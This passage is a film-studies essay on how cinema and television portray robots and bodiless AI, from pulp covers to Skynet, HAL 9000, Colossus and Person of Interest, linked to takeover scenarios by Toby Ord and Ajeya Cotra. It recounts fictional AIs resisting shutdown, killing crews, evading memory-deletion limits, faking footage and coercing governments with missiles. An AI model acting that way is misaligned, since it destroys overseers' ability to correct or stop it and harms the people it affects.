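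Alpha also appeared at the London Radio Exhibition of 1932 as a publicity stunt for the electronics firm Mullard, according to Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot (1932)*. It held a revolver at Macy's and still had a pistol at the San Diego exposition of 1935. The organizers of those shows evidently didn't expect the shooting story to keep customers away.

### What a cover had to do

Magazines also needed to attract customers. Hugo Gernsback launched *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to science fiction, in April 1926, and hired Frank R. Paul to paint its covers. Paul had trained as an architect, and his machines are usually more convincing than his people. His August 1927 cover shows the Martians' three-legged fighting machines from H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. They look like enormous metal creatures, but a Martian drives each one from inside.

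A newsstand displayed dozens of magazines close together, and a passer-by might look at each for only a second or two. In that time, the cover had to show what sort of stories the magazine contained and suggest that something exciting happened in them. A metal man could do both, because the metal identified the magazine as science fiction and the human shape let an artist show the thing chasing or grabbing someone. A telephone exchange or a cabinet of switches would have been much harder to show in action. This explanation fits what covers had to do, but showing that robots sold more copies would require sales figures for issues with and without them on the cover.

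A frightening robot on a magazine cover was not always a villain in the story. Robert Fuqua painted the robot from Eando Binder's "I, Robot" for the January 1939 cover of *Amazing Stories*. The robot, Adam Link, narrates the story, in which people wrongly accuse him of killing his maker. Frank Kelly Freas's cover for the October 1953 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* shows a giant robot holding an injured man in its palm. The robot looks sorry, or perhaps puzzled.

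Many people know the Freas picture because the rock group Queen had him adapt it for the album *News of the World* (1977), and this kind of fame distorts the history. Books and exhibitions reproduce covers that are striking or already familiar, so a reader who knows the pulps from such collections may think that most covers showed robots. Covers also showed spaceships, alien monsters and future cities. To measure how common robots were, someone would have to go through complete runs of the magazines and count the dull covers too.

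### An actor in a suit

Film robots had to move, but real machines of the time needed their feet bolted to the floor, so filmmakers usually put a person inside. Floyd Buckley played the Automaton in *The Master Mystery*. Brigitte Helm, who played Maria in *Metropolis*, also wore the robot's body, a shell of wood filler shaped on a cast of her own body and painted to look like metal. An actor could walk, turn and grab someone on cue, and could repeat the scene if the camera jammed. A working machine would have taken years to build and probably wouldn't have done these things as well.

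Studios could also reuse costumes. Republic Pictures, which made cheap weekly serials, used the robot from *Mysterious Doctor Satan* (1940) again in *Zombies of the Stratosphere* (1952). The robot looks like a hot-water tank with arms. In the earlier serial it belongs to a criminal who wants to control an army of such machines from a distance, a plot similar to Deed's from twenty years before.

Though cheaper than the alternatives, a robot suit was still too expensive for some filmmakers. When Phil Tucker made *Robot Monster* (1953), he couldn't afford one, so he hired an actor who owned a gorilla suit and gave him a helmet. The cost of costumes helps explain why film robots have two arms and two legs and are roughly the height of a tall man. It doesn't explain why so many of them are evil, since a friendly robot also needs an actor.

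### Asimov's objection, Gort and Robby

The writer Isaac Asimov grew up reading science fiction magazines and became tired of robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind these stories the "Frankenstein complex". As Horáková summarises his view, *R.U.R.* had turned the old quarrel between a maker and his artificial servant into a war between robots and humanity. Asimov preferred to think of a robot as a machine with a computer in it, which engineers would design to be safe like any other tool.

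Asimov put this into practice in "Robbie" (1940), about a robot nursemaid, and in "Runaround" (1942), which set out his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. In "Runaround" the trouble comes from badly set instructions, not from malice in the robot. A robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch a chemical from a dangerous pool, but its makers have strengthened the rule that it protect itself because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, that rule and the rule to obey balance, so the robot keeps circling while the men who need the chemical are in danger.

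Asimov's complaint fits *R.U.R.* and the Alpha story better than it fits the early films, in which metal men mostly did what criminals told them. Some robots in 1950s films were also hard to classify. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space called Klaatu lands in Washington with Gort, a smooth silver robot played by the very tall Lock Martin. After a soldier shoots Klaatu, Gort melts the army's weapons with a beam from its visor. Later a woman stops it from attacking her by saying a few words Klaatu has taught her. Gort seems to be an obedient bodyguard until Klaatu explains that his people have given robots like it permanent power to punish aggression, and that they can't take it back. The film presents this as the way to peace, though the same arrangement could easily be the premise of a horror film.

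Robby, the robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), is closer to Asimov's idea. He cooks, makes dresses and produces whisky. When his owner, Dr Morbius, orders him to shoot a visiting officer as a demonstration, the conflict with his built-in rule against harming people nearly burns out his circuits. MGM is said to have spent around $100,000 on him, a lot for a costume, and used him again in another film the following year. The killer in *Forbidden Planet* is a monster that a vast alien machine creates from Morbius's unconscious mind. It is invisible, so the film-makers had to show its footprints, and then its outline where it runs into an electric fence.

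## The Terminator films: what Skynet is and what the audience sees

In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, Skynet is a military computer network that destroys civilisation in a nuclear war. The audience only hears about this, and spends most of the film watching a robot chase a waitress, Sarah Connor, around Los Angeles.

### How Skynet starts the war

Most of what the first film reveals about Skynet comes from Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future who has come to protect Sarah. His main speech about it, given while they hide in a parking garage, is only 47 words long in the transcript in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*. Reese describes new defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says they became intelligent, judged all people a threat, including those on their own side, and chose extermination "in a microsecond". Later he tells the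 police that a company called Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet for SAC-NORAD, according to Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*. "SAC-NORAD" joins the names of the command that ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles and the command that watched for incoming attacks.

Reese's speech doesn't explain how the computers carried out their decision, but according to the opening caption, the machines "rose from the ashes of the nuclear fire" (Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki, *The Terminator*), so the nuclear war came first. Cameron's *Terminator* (1982), a prose version of the story written before the script, is more explicit. People build an AI to control their bombers and to launch missiles with nuclear, chemical and biological warheads, and it turns the weapons of both sides on their makers. Patrol machines hunt down the survivors only after the cities have fallen. The only reference to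 running an industry without people, a problem that takes up much of the debate about real AI, is a passing mention of robots in "automated factories".

Cameron also changed the computer's motive. In the 1982 version, it considers humans obsolete and wants to replace their folly with real order, which is fairly close to contempt. In the finished film, the only motive Reese gives in his speech is that the computer saw people as a threat.

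Critics often connect Skynet with Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* and Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) both do so. But Reagan announced the plan in March 1983, eight months after the date on Cameron's treatment, so it can't be the source of the premise. It may have affected later versions, since the fourth draft of the script, *Terminator* (Cameron, 1983), is dated four weeks after Reagan's speech. It probably also made Skynet more topical for audiences in 1984.

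*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the war began. The US military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and removes human decisions from the process. The system learns very fast, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches nuclear missiles at Russia, according to The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn*, and the missiles Russia launches in return fall on Skynet's operators.

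Skynet has no robot body when it starts the war, but it controls a large arsenal that the US government gave it. It therefore has a much easier job than the AI in Toby Ord's story, which starts with only an internet connection. The films support only part of the argument that dangerous AI needs no body, because they show only that it doesn't need a humanoid one.

The robot that hunts Sarah, a model fans know as the T-800, comes at the end of this history. When a police psychologist asks why the computer didn't just kill the resistance leader, John Connor, Reese replies that the resistance had already smashed Skynet's defence grid and won, so killing Connor then would have changed nothing. Skynet instead sends the robot back in time to kill his mother, Sarah, before he is born.

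### What fills the running time

The 1984 film opens in the later part of the story. Filmsite describes huge machines hunting people through ruins and a tank-like vehicle driving over human skulls. In the sequel's script, a metal foot crushes a skull. Both openings show the war against the robots but only mention the nuclear war in words.

After Reese tells the police about Skynet, the rest of the first film is mostly a chase. The robot attacks the police station and kills 17 officers, finds Sarah and Reese at a motel, pursues them on a motorcycle and then in a tanker truck, and follows them into a factory after the truck explodes. By Filmsite's count, Reese is the robot's 27th victim. In the sequel, the nuclear war kills three billion people.

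The second film has a similar balance. Garden of Memory's *Judgment Day* (2025) calls the Terminator's account of Skynet "a brief bit of exposition". When the robot later explains everything to Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, Sarah summarises the conversation in a few sentences of voice-over. The synopsis in Filmsite's *Terminator 2* divides the film into five action sequences, the last running from a helicopter chase to a fight in a steel mill. A synopsis is only a rough guide to running time, but this one probably understates how much of the film is action, because conversations usually take more words to summarise than gunfights of the same length.

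The robot in the first film occasionally does things that software could do without a body. When Sarah telephones her mother, the robot answers in her mother's voice and gets Sarah to reveal where she is hiding. In the 1982 treatment, it also answers the radio in a police car it has stolen, so convincingly that nobody notices. In the finished film, though, the audience sees the robot holding the telephone, and it then has to travel to the motel and kick down the door.

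The factory at the end contains real industrial robots made by GMF. Reese switches them on so that their movement will hide his and Sarah's. They have no faces and don't respond to the people around them, and the film treats them as background machinery.

### Why there is a killer in the room

Cameron says the film began with a dream he had in 1982, when he fell ill in Rome, where he had gone for the release of his first feature, *Piranha II*. He dreamed of a metal torso dragging itself away from an explosion with kitchen knives in its hands. The story has become a legend about the making of the film, and Mikulec repeats it in *James Cameron's 'Terminator' is a true classic*, along with the claim that Cameron's agent called the idea stupid. The dream matches the climax, where the robot's upper half crawls after Sarah, but nobody can check it, and Cameron might remember it as more like the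 film than it was.

The 1982 treatment gives the story some support. Its robot carries a razor knife and cuts open the legs of murdered women, looking for surgical screws that would identify the right Sarah Connor. This is a slasher plot, and Cameron has said he took John Carpenter's *Halloween* (1978) as his model because Carpenter had made it cheaply. A slasher film needs a killer who can physically reach the victims. If Cameron remembers correctly, he imagined the skeleton first and invented Skynet to explain it, so the film is a poor example of someone trying to picture dangerous AI and settling on a robot.

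The rules of time travel also require Skynet to send a body, because a computer program can't go back by itself. Reese explains that nothing dead can make the journey, so the robot has to wear living tissue and can't bring a ray gun. The rule let Cameron use an actor without metal make-up for much of the film and set most of the action in ordinary streets.

The film's budget was only about $6.4 million, and Scified's *Creating The Terminator Part 3*, a fan history, attributes the small scale of the future-war scenes to it. This helps explain why the audience sees so little of the war, but not why the film has a robot. Cameron needed the mechanical skeleton for the chase, even though a computer screen and an actor's voice would have cost less.

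Cameron apparently used an actor's body to pitch the film, too. According to a much-repeated story, which may have been embellished, Lance Henriksen arrived early for Cameron's meeting with the financier John Daly and kicked the door open, wearing a leather jacket, fake cuts and gold foil on his teeth. The robot is supposed to pass unnoticed among people, and the treatment describes its face as handsome "in an utterly unremarkable way". Cameron admitted that casting a bodybuilder, Arnold Schwarzenegger, made no sense, but thought audiences would forgive this if the result was exciting enough.

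Some of the material about Skynet's makers never reached the released film. In the treatment, Sarah finds the manufacturer in a telephone directory and persuades Reese to travel to Silicon Valley with her. She wants to wreck its plant and burn its files so that the defence computer will never exist. Cameron later cut a sequence called "Sarah Fights Back", which apparently came from this plan, along with two scenes at the end. Hope Of The Future's *Deleted scenes*, a fan page that quotes the DVD notes, describes how a technician sends the crushed robot's processor to the research department and the building turns out to belong to Cyberdyne. The cuts improved the pace of the chase but left much less about the company responsible for Skynet.

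### Skynet in the sequels

*Terminator 2* brings the company back. Dyson has a house, a wife and a son, and he is horrified to learn what his work will cause. The heroes break into Cyberdyne to destroy the processor and metal arm left over from the first robot, and Dyson dies setting off the explosion. Skynet doesn't exist yet, so the audience instead sees the people and parts it will come from. The plan makes sense only if the whole danger depends on one laboratory, which also gives the film a physical target.

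When Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, later recalled how they planned the sequel, they talked about which robots should fight. One idea was to have two Schwarzeneggers, which Wisher thought would be boring. They chose a liquid-metal robot that can pass for a policeman.

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) comes closest to the warnings about bodiless AI. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3*, Skynet uses a virus to trick the American military into granting it autonomy. The heroes go to a bunker expecting to destroy its core, and learn too late that there isn't one, because Skynet is software running on computers all over the world, like the hidden copies in Ord's story. But the film still gives the audience a robot to look at, the new T-X, which looks like a woman and can control other machines remotely. In a scene described in RellimZone's *Movie Review* (2013),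 she walks up to each emergency vehicle to activate it, then sends them all after John Connor by remote control while she drives a crane.

The next two sequels give Skynet a human face. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), it appears on a screen as a scientist, played by Helena Bonham Carter, and explains its plan. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Matt Smith plays it in human form. Skynet is easier to see in these films than in any earlier one, but the audience is watching an actor talk. Film villains often need to explain themselves to their enemies, which a defence network has no need to do. *Terminator 3* hides Skynet more thoroughly, and Skynet's lack of a body matters most to the plot in that film.

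### What Cameron has said since

Cameron now talks more about the computers than about the skeleton. In a 2023 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CTV News, quoted by the Argentine channel Canal 26, he complained that people had ignored the warning he gave in 1984. He called the militarisation of AI the greatest danger. He expected something like a nuclear arms race, because each country would assume its rivals were going to build AI weapons anyway. Computers might then fight a war so fast that nobody could stop an attack or correct a mistake.

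Cameron also suggested that companies teach AI greed when they build it to make money, while armies teach it paranoia. The point about armies fits Reese's speech, since Skynet is a defence system that comes to see everyone as a threat. These remarks show which part of his story Cameron takes seriously, but they aren't evidence about how real weapons behave.

Cameron's claim to have given a warning is partly fair. The treatment shows that in 1982 he had the idea of an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. But it describes how the computer turned on people in only about 85 words, out of 17,000 by Mikulec's count, so the warning was easy to miss.

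### What viewers take away

A close reading can show that Skynet starts the war before it builds its robot army and that the robots get most of the screen time, but it can't show what people remember. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a 2026 textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, Curtin claims that most viewers remember the apocalypse and the dangerous machines rather than the robot that learns to value human life. That is plausible, but Curtin gives no measurement of it. The chapter cites a poll of Americans about AI, but the reported results cover topics such as medical diagnosis and voice assistants, not memories of the film.

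Individual viewers have responded to different parts of the films. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, argues that the killer cyborgs made the threat from AI feel distant. But he also reports that a recent cinema audience went noticeably quiet when Sarah berated Dyson for his work, a scene about an engineer's responsibility. Roberts takes the silence as a sign that Cameron's foresight was sinking in, though the audience may have gone quiet because the scene was well acted. At least one viewer remembered the computer, since an essay on the website of Rhizome, a digital art organisation, recounts how Skynet became self-aware and fought back when its creators tried to destroy it.

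## How films show an AI that has no body

The *Terminator* films mostly keep Skynet off the screen and show its robots instead. Film-makers who give a leading part to a computer with no robot body need something to film and something for the actors to respond to. Stoehr, in an essay on Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), notes that even a film about disembodied existence needs particular images and sounds.

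A bodiless AI can leave an actor with no one to play against. In *Demon Seed* (1977), Julie Christie plays Susan, a woman trapped in her own house by a computer called Proteus. The film blog Craneshot (2023) calls the film "basically a two-hander", so Christie needs an impressive opponent. Robert Vaughn voiced Proteus, but according to the web page *Evil AI @ The Movies*, he and Christie never met during the production.

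Filmmakers have used six main devices: a voice, a lens or light, shots from the machine's point of view, text and graphics on screens, a human face on a monitor or in a hologram, and a room that stands for the mind. *2001* gives its computer, HAL 9000, all of these except the face.

### A voice with no visible source

The best-known theory of the unseen voice comes from *The Voice in Cinema* (Chion, 1999), a translation of a 1982 French book by the composer and critic Michel Chion. He starts from the old word "acousmatic", which describes a sound that people hear without seeing its source. Followers of Pythagoras are said to have listened to him through a curtain so that the sight of him wouldn't distract them. Chion calls a film character who is heard but not seen, or not yet seen, an acousmêtre.

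An acousmêtre is a character who is heard but not seen. In its fullest form, it has a stake in the story, unlike an ordinary narrator, and might come into view at any moment. On the radio nobody can appear, and in a theatre the audience can hear that an offstage voice comes from somewhere else. But a cinema's loudspeaker is behind the screen, so an unseen character's voice seems to come from the picture.

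Chion gives the acousmêtre, a speaker we hear but can't see, four powers: being everywhere, seeing everything, knowing everything and being able to do anything. The speaker could be anywhere, even behind us, and so is in a good position to see us. Someone who sees everything seems to know everything, and that much knowledge seems to bring control. Chion calls this magical thinking by listeners, who attribute these powers to the voice. He adds that a being with limited powers disturbs us more than an all-powerful one if we don't know where the limits are. He traces all this to infancy, when a mother's voice seemed to be everywhere. He doesn't test that explanation, but his description of how films work could be right even if the explanation is wrong.

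An unseen speaker's powers last only while the speaker stays hidden. In *The Wizard of Oz* (1939), a dog pulls a curtain aside, and the thundering voice turns out to belong to an ordinary man with a microphone and a smoke machine. Chion calls this de-acousmatisation, and says it is complete only when the audience sees the mouth. Showing just a hand or the back of a neck leaves some of the mystery intact. In Fritz Lang's *The Testament of Dr. Mabuse*, two prisoners tear down a curtain and find a loudspeaker, a microphone and a cut-out silhouette. They find no camera, although the voice has been reacting to its visitors' slightest movements, and neither prisoner asks how it could see.

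A computer has no mouth for the characters to find, so by Chion's reasoning its voice should keep some of its power however hard they look. But a computer also fits his definition awkwardly, because it has no face that might come into view. Chion includes it anyway, as the voice of a "Machine-Being", and HAL is one of his main examples.

### HAL's lens and voice

HAL runs *Discovery*, a spaceship on its way to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three more in hibernation. Walsh (2020) writes in *I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that* that all we see of HAL is a series of impassive red lenses around the ship. The lenses look the same when HAL is playing chess as when it is killing someone. Kubrick certainly treats the lens as an eye, and he often cuts to it when HAL is listening. Whether a glowing dot makes people feel watched is a question for experiments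 on eyes.

HAL's lens has no expression, so the voice has to supply the personality. Douglas Rain speaks HAL's lines quietly and evenly, even when HAL refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. The A.V. Club's *2001* attributes the fame of that scene to Rain's soothing tone. It argues that if a murderous computer were enough to make a scene famous, television would show clips of *Demon Seed* every few months. The comparison is weak because the two films differ in many other ways.

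Chion says that HAL has eyes in its voice. Kubrick doesn't show a lens every time HAL speaks or notices something, because the voice alone makes it seem present throughout the ship. The film website mxdwn describes the resulting staging problem, in which Bowman is in a small pod outside and his opponent occupies the whole of *Discovery*. The lens gives Kubrick something to cut to, but it also makes a system that runs the entire ship look like one person with a single viewpoint.

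In *Alphaville* (1965), Jean-Luc Godard used a voice and a light to portray Alpha 60, a computer that governs a city, as something very unlike a person. Its voice is a slow croak, reportedly that of a man who had lost his larynx and spoke through an artificial one, and it sometimes comments on the story like a narrator. Godard sometimes shows a lamp behind a turning fan, and during an interrogation he shows microphones swinging around the prisoner, but none of these objects becomes the computer's face. He filmed in the Paris of the time, without futuristic sets, so ordinary lobbies and corridors seem to belong to the machine. This suits a computer that rules through a city's institutions. But the voice still suggests a body, because it sounds as if it comes from an injured throat.

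### Seeing what the computer sees

Bowman and Poole begin to doubt HAL when it predicts that an antenna part will fail and they can find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod so that HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect it if it proves mistaken. Kubrick then shows their mouths in silence. Movie Outline's *2001 A Space Odyssey* describes the camera going back and forth between them. The audience realises that HAL is reading their lips through the window, but the astronauts don't.

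Gizmodo's *Lip reading in 2001* argues that HAL frightens us because we don't know how far its reach extends, which is close to Chion's point about hidden limits. The lip-reading scene answers only part of that question, though the article treats it as settling the matter. Viewers learn that HAL can read lips but not yet that it will use a pod to kill. The intermission comes next, so the first audiences had to wait to find out.

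The point-of-view shot shows only that HAL has obtained some information, though Movie Outline takes the scene as proof that HAL has emotions and malicious intent. Viewers have to find a machine's motive outside such a shot. According to *2001*, Machine Vision UiB's database entry on the scene, HAL decides to kill the men because it fears that disconnection would endanger the mission. The A.V. Club considers self-preservation a fair interpretation. These two readings are compatible, because a computer that has to complete a mission has a reason to stay switched on. The sequel, *2010* (1984), explains that HAL broke down after officials gave it contradictory orders that required it to lie.

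The shot also makes HAL watch as a person would, with the camera swinging from the man who is speaking to the man who answers. A computer with a picture of both mouths could analyse them together, while also watching every other room on the ship. A film could split the screen to suggest this, but the audience would then have trouble following the conversation.

*Demon Seed* makes the machine's view look less natural. In *Enter the Blue Void*, McKenzie explains that a blue glint appears in the house's security cameras when Proteus takes them over, and that the director, Cammell, stretches the image to mark what Proteus sees. The film uses this view when Susan steps out of the shower. According to *Demon Seed (1977)*, an entry in an online project about computers in film, the audience shares the computer's voyeurism, as it does in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The stretched picture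 makes the camera seem less human, but Proteus seems like a peeping tom because of what it chooses to look at.

Later in the film, Susan threatens to cut herself open with a carving knife rather than bear the child that Proteus wants from her. One of her patients, a little girl called Amy, rings the doorbell, and the stretched image shows the bell electrocuting her. Susan believes what she sees and drops the knife, so Proteus has threatened her without needing a robot. Proteus then tells her to look at the screen again, and Amy is unharmed. As McKenzie points out, the fabricated footage fools the audience as well as Susan.

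### Deaths on a display

HAL kills Poole while Poole is working outside the ship. It takes control of his pod, which turns and moves towards him. The audience next sees Poole tumbling through space with a severed air line. Bowman goes after him in another pod. While Bowman is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Kubrick shows HAL's killing of the hibernating crew mainly through instruments. The entry on the scene by Machine Vision UiB describes a computer screen on which the men's pulses go flat and captions flash up, ending with "life functions terminated". Nobody struggles or cries out. Another entry in the online project, titled *2001*, notes that only the beeping of the warning system marks the deaths.

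The instrument readings are a more accurate picture of bodiless AI than a red lens, because software can harm someone who depends on a machine without there being a visible attacker. Staff in a real hospital or power station might also first learn of the trouble from a screen. But the instruments show only what is happening to the victims. The first caption reports a computer malfunction, and someone who had missed the earlier scenes might think that the equipment had broken down. The audience knows that HAL is responsible because the film has already given HAL a voice and a motive.

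*Demon Seed* shows abstract patterns on screens when Proteus speaks. McKenzie reads their colours as a code, in which red means terror and an unnatural blue links the computer to Susan, who often wears blue. The patterns are useful to a director because they move without imitating a face. The audience can see from them that Proteus is present, but not what it is doing. The Entity in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films has a similar graphic form. Plain text can be more informative, but the audience has to stop and read it, which may be why Colossus begins with written messages and later acquires a voice.

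### A face on the monitor

Giving the AI a face solves both practical problems. The British comedy *Red Dwarf* began as radio sketches about an astronaut and his ship's computer, which needed only a voice. When its writers moved the idea to television in 1988, the computer, now called Holly, became a human head on a screen. Norman Lovett played Holly first, and Hattie Hayridge took over in the third series. *Mercy* (2026) uses the same device more seriously. Rebecca Ferguson plays an AI judge who questions the accused man from a screen.

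Holograms give the actor even more freedom. A hologram can walk around the set and stand beside another character, so the scene becomes an ordinary one between two actors. Carredano's *Unseen Voices* mentions the holograms of *Star Trek* in a short survey of how films and series portray AI.

Of the six devices, the face probably misleads most, because an actor's eyebrows convey doubt or contempt whether or not the script gives the computer any such feeling. The later *Terminator* sequels have the same problem when actors play Skynet. Software could show a different face to each person it talks to, or none. *Red Dwarf* comes closer to showing this than most serious films do, because its computer changes from a man's face to a woman's and the crew keep talking to it.

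### A room that stands for the mind

Bowman gets back into *Discovery* through an emergency airlock and goes to disconnect HAL. Maloney, in *Film as Database*, times the shutdown sequence at 7 minutes 33 seconds. Bowman floats into a small, red-lit compartment and releases HAL's memory blocks one by one. HAL asks him to stop and says that it is afraid and that its mind is going. Then it recites the introduction it learned when it was new and sings "Daisy" as its voice slows and deepens.

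According to the *2001* entry, human and computer reverse roles when Bowman disconnects HAL. Bowman works methodically and hardly speaks, as HAL did when it killed the sleeping crew, while HAL pleads for its life. The scene is moving partly because of this reversal, and it shows a computer with no body dying much as a person would.

Chion is most interested in the moment when HAL stops pleading and starts reciting. He thinks HAL changes then from a living character into an "acousmachine", a voice that only plays back a recording. The same thing happens in *Mabuse*, where the voice behind the curtain keeps issuing its threat after the prisoners have exposed the loudspeaker. Chion says HAL dies in "no-place", since the voice leaves no body behind. That describes the sound well, but the picture shows Bowman in a particular room. The room serves the same purpose as the curtain in *Oz*, because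 HAL can no longer stop Bowman once he is inside it.

A spaceship so far from Earth would need a computer on board, so it is reasonable for HAL to have a room. The way HAL fails is harder to believe, because pulling memory out of a running computer would be more likely to crash it than to return it to its earliest memories. The bigger problem is that the room makes an AI seem to be in one location, where someone can switch it off. Even in *2001*, this is true only of the ship's computer. Mission Control has another 9000 on Earth, the one that reported HAL's mistake about the antenna, and nothing Bowman does affects it. Toby Ord's imagined AI, with thousands of hidden copies, would have no such room.

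### *Her* and the voice without menace

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), the lonely Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system that talks to him through an earpiece. FilmDaft's *L'acousmêtre in Film* lists the film as an example of Chion's idea. Samantha has several of the acousmêtre's powers. It can read Theodore's email in a moment, and it sees through the lens of a small device in his shirt pocket. But it is affectionate and funny, and never threatens him.

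An unseen voice does not always frighten people. In *Voices without bodies 2*, Coyne (2026) sums up the four powers of the acousmêtre, a character who is heard but not seen, as authority, which describes HAL better than Samantha. Chion more carefully describes the powers as usually malevolent and occasionally protective. HAL is menacing because it speaks calmly while controlling the air supply.

In *Her*, Jonze portrays the bodiless Samantha mainly by filming Theodore as he listens to her. For long stretches the audience watches Joaquin Phoenix's face while Scarlett Johansson speaks. Johansson recorded the part after filming, replacing Samantha Morton, who had spoken the lines on set for Phoenix to answer. When Theodore and Samantha first have sex, the screen goes black and only the voices continue. Later a young woman volunteers to act as Samantha's body, wearing an earpiece and a tiny camera,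 but Theodore can't go through with it because he keeps seeing a stranger. The voice in *The Wizard of Oz* turns out to have a real, if disappointing, body behind it, but neither Theodore nor the audience accepts the young woman's body as Samantha's.

The most accurate scene in *Her* comes when Samantha briefly stops answering. Theodore panics and runs through the city until the voice returns, then sits on the steps of a subway station. He watches the passers-by, many of them talking to their own devices, and asks whether Samantha is talking to anyone else. Samantha says it is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Until then, the single name and voice have let Theodore, and probably most of the audience, think of Samantha as one woman on the telephone, and Jonze uses the passers-by and this answer to correct that impression.

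### Can film show bodiless AI?

Films can show an AI without a body. The flat lines in *2001*, the false pictures of Amy and the crowd on the subway steps all show software affecting people without a robot. The claim that films need a body to show an AI is much harder to defend than the claim that they tend to turn software into a single character. Each of those scenes depends on earlier ones that gave the computer a name and a voice, so that the audience would know who was acting.

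HAL may have strengthened this habit. The *2001* entry calls it arguably the most influential homicidal AI in cinema, and Dazed's *How Stanley Kubrick's HAL 9000 laid the blueprint for AI in film* makes a similar claim in its title. Neither claim is a count of later films, and a few famous examples can't show how many directors considered a bodiless computer but chose a robot because it was easier to film.

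The bodiless computers in these films often end up controlling machines that can move. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Demon Seed*, Proteus escapes through the one terminal its makers forgot to shut down, in a house that also contains a primitive one-armed robot. It uses the robot to overpower Susan, then builds a large folding metal shape that kills a visitor, and finally produces a child who speaks with its voice. HAL uses a pod to kill Poole, but it can kill the sleeping astronauts without one because it already controls their life support.

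## Films and series in which AI acts through people, money and infrastructure

Screenwriters who don't want a robot army usually give the computer control of something people need or fear, such as missiles, bank accounts or telephone lines, which it uses to make them act on its behalf. Toby Ord's imagined AI gains power in much the same way, so these stories show how well popular drama can portray the danger he describes.

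### Missiles as hostages in *Colossus*

In Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own reactor so that no enemy can disable it, but now he can't disable it either. Colossus soon reports that "there is another system", a Soviet computer called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two machines begin with simple multiplication and quickly move on to a language that nobody can follow.

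When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and the governments hurriedly restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys an oil field and a town in Siberia. After this, the computers usually need only threats to get their way. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer because the computers threaten to attack Moscow. When some of Forbin's programmers try to overload Colossus, it has them executed and names their replacements.

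Skynet uses its missiles to kill people, whereas Colossus mostly uses them to force governments to obey it. A missile is more useful to Colossus unfired, because Colossus can make the same threat with it again the next day. It doesn't have to recruit anyone, since a government that gives in will pass the order on to its own soldiers and engineers. Colossus needs those people to service its missiles and to build the bigger computer it wants on Crete, which would displace the island's 500,000 inhabitants. The film illustrates Ajeya Cotra's point that AI might take and keep control while still relying on human labour.

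That reliance gives the humans their one chance, because technicians have to handle the warheads. The two governments start replacing the triggers with fakes. Colossus watches Forbin day and night, so he gets some privacy by pretending that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, and she helps him stay in touch with the others. But Colossus has known about the fake triggers all along. In a worldwide broadcast it offers humanity a choice between plenty and "the peace of unburied dead", then detonates two missiles, killing thousands. At the end Forbin is still defiant, but nobody has found a way to stop Colossus.

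Colossus states its demands in messages and, later, through a synthetic voice. The audience sees how much power it has when presidents and generals obey. The computer manufacturer Control Data reportedly lent the production $4.8 million worth of real equipment, but the cabinets are much less frightening than the leaders' obedience.

### Hired helpers in *Person of Interest*

*Person of Interest*, a television series created by Jonathan Nolan, ran for 103 episodes from 2011 to 2016. Harold Finch, a programmer, has built the US government a surveillance system called the Machine, which analyses phone calls, emails and camera feeds to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores. For each one, it gives Finch only a Social Security number, often by ringing a public telephone. Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to find the person, work out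 whether they are the victim or the killer, and intervene.

Finch limits what the Machine can tell him because he fears what it might do with more influence. In the second season, viewers learn that it has evaded another of his limits. He had programmed it to delete its memory every night, so it invented a businessman called Ernest Thornhill, set up a company in his name and hired office workers to type its memories back in from printed sheets. The typists, who think they have a dull data-entry job, are the kind of unwitting helpers that Ord's AI could most easily recruit. The Machine also secretly arranges for its hardware to be moved to a new location, which would be hard for a computer to do on its own.

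The third season introduces a rival system, Samaritan. John Greer, a former British spy who runs a private intelligence firm, wants the government to give Samaritan access to the same surveillance feeds. He secretly builds up a violent privacy group, then uses the fear it creates to get that access. Samaritan employs a network of operatives and kills people it considers disruptive. In one episode it attacks the stock market. When the two systems negotiate, the Machine speaks through Root, a hacker who receives its instructions through an implant in her ear, and Samaritan speaks through a small boy.

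A long series can show this kind of power more easily than a film can. *Person of Interest* began as a crime show with a new case each week, so viewers had spent many hours with the Machine before they had to think much about its goals. They mostly saw its effects on one person at a time, which gave the actors scenes to play. A stranger who already knows your name and where you'll be at noon is easier to dramatise than a system that reads everybody's email.

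Even so, the writers eventually put the Machine in a case. By the fourth season it has spread across equipment on the electricity grid. When Samaritan attacks it there, Finch's team saves a compressed copy on memory chips and carries them in the case through a gunfight. In the last season Finch releases a virus that destroys Samaritan and damages much of the world's computing. The virus also disables the Machine, which later restores itself from a satellite.

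### The Entity and its deputy

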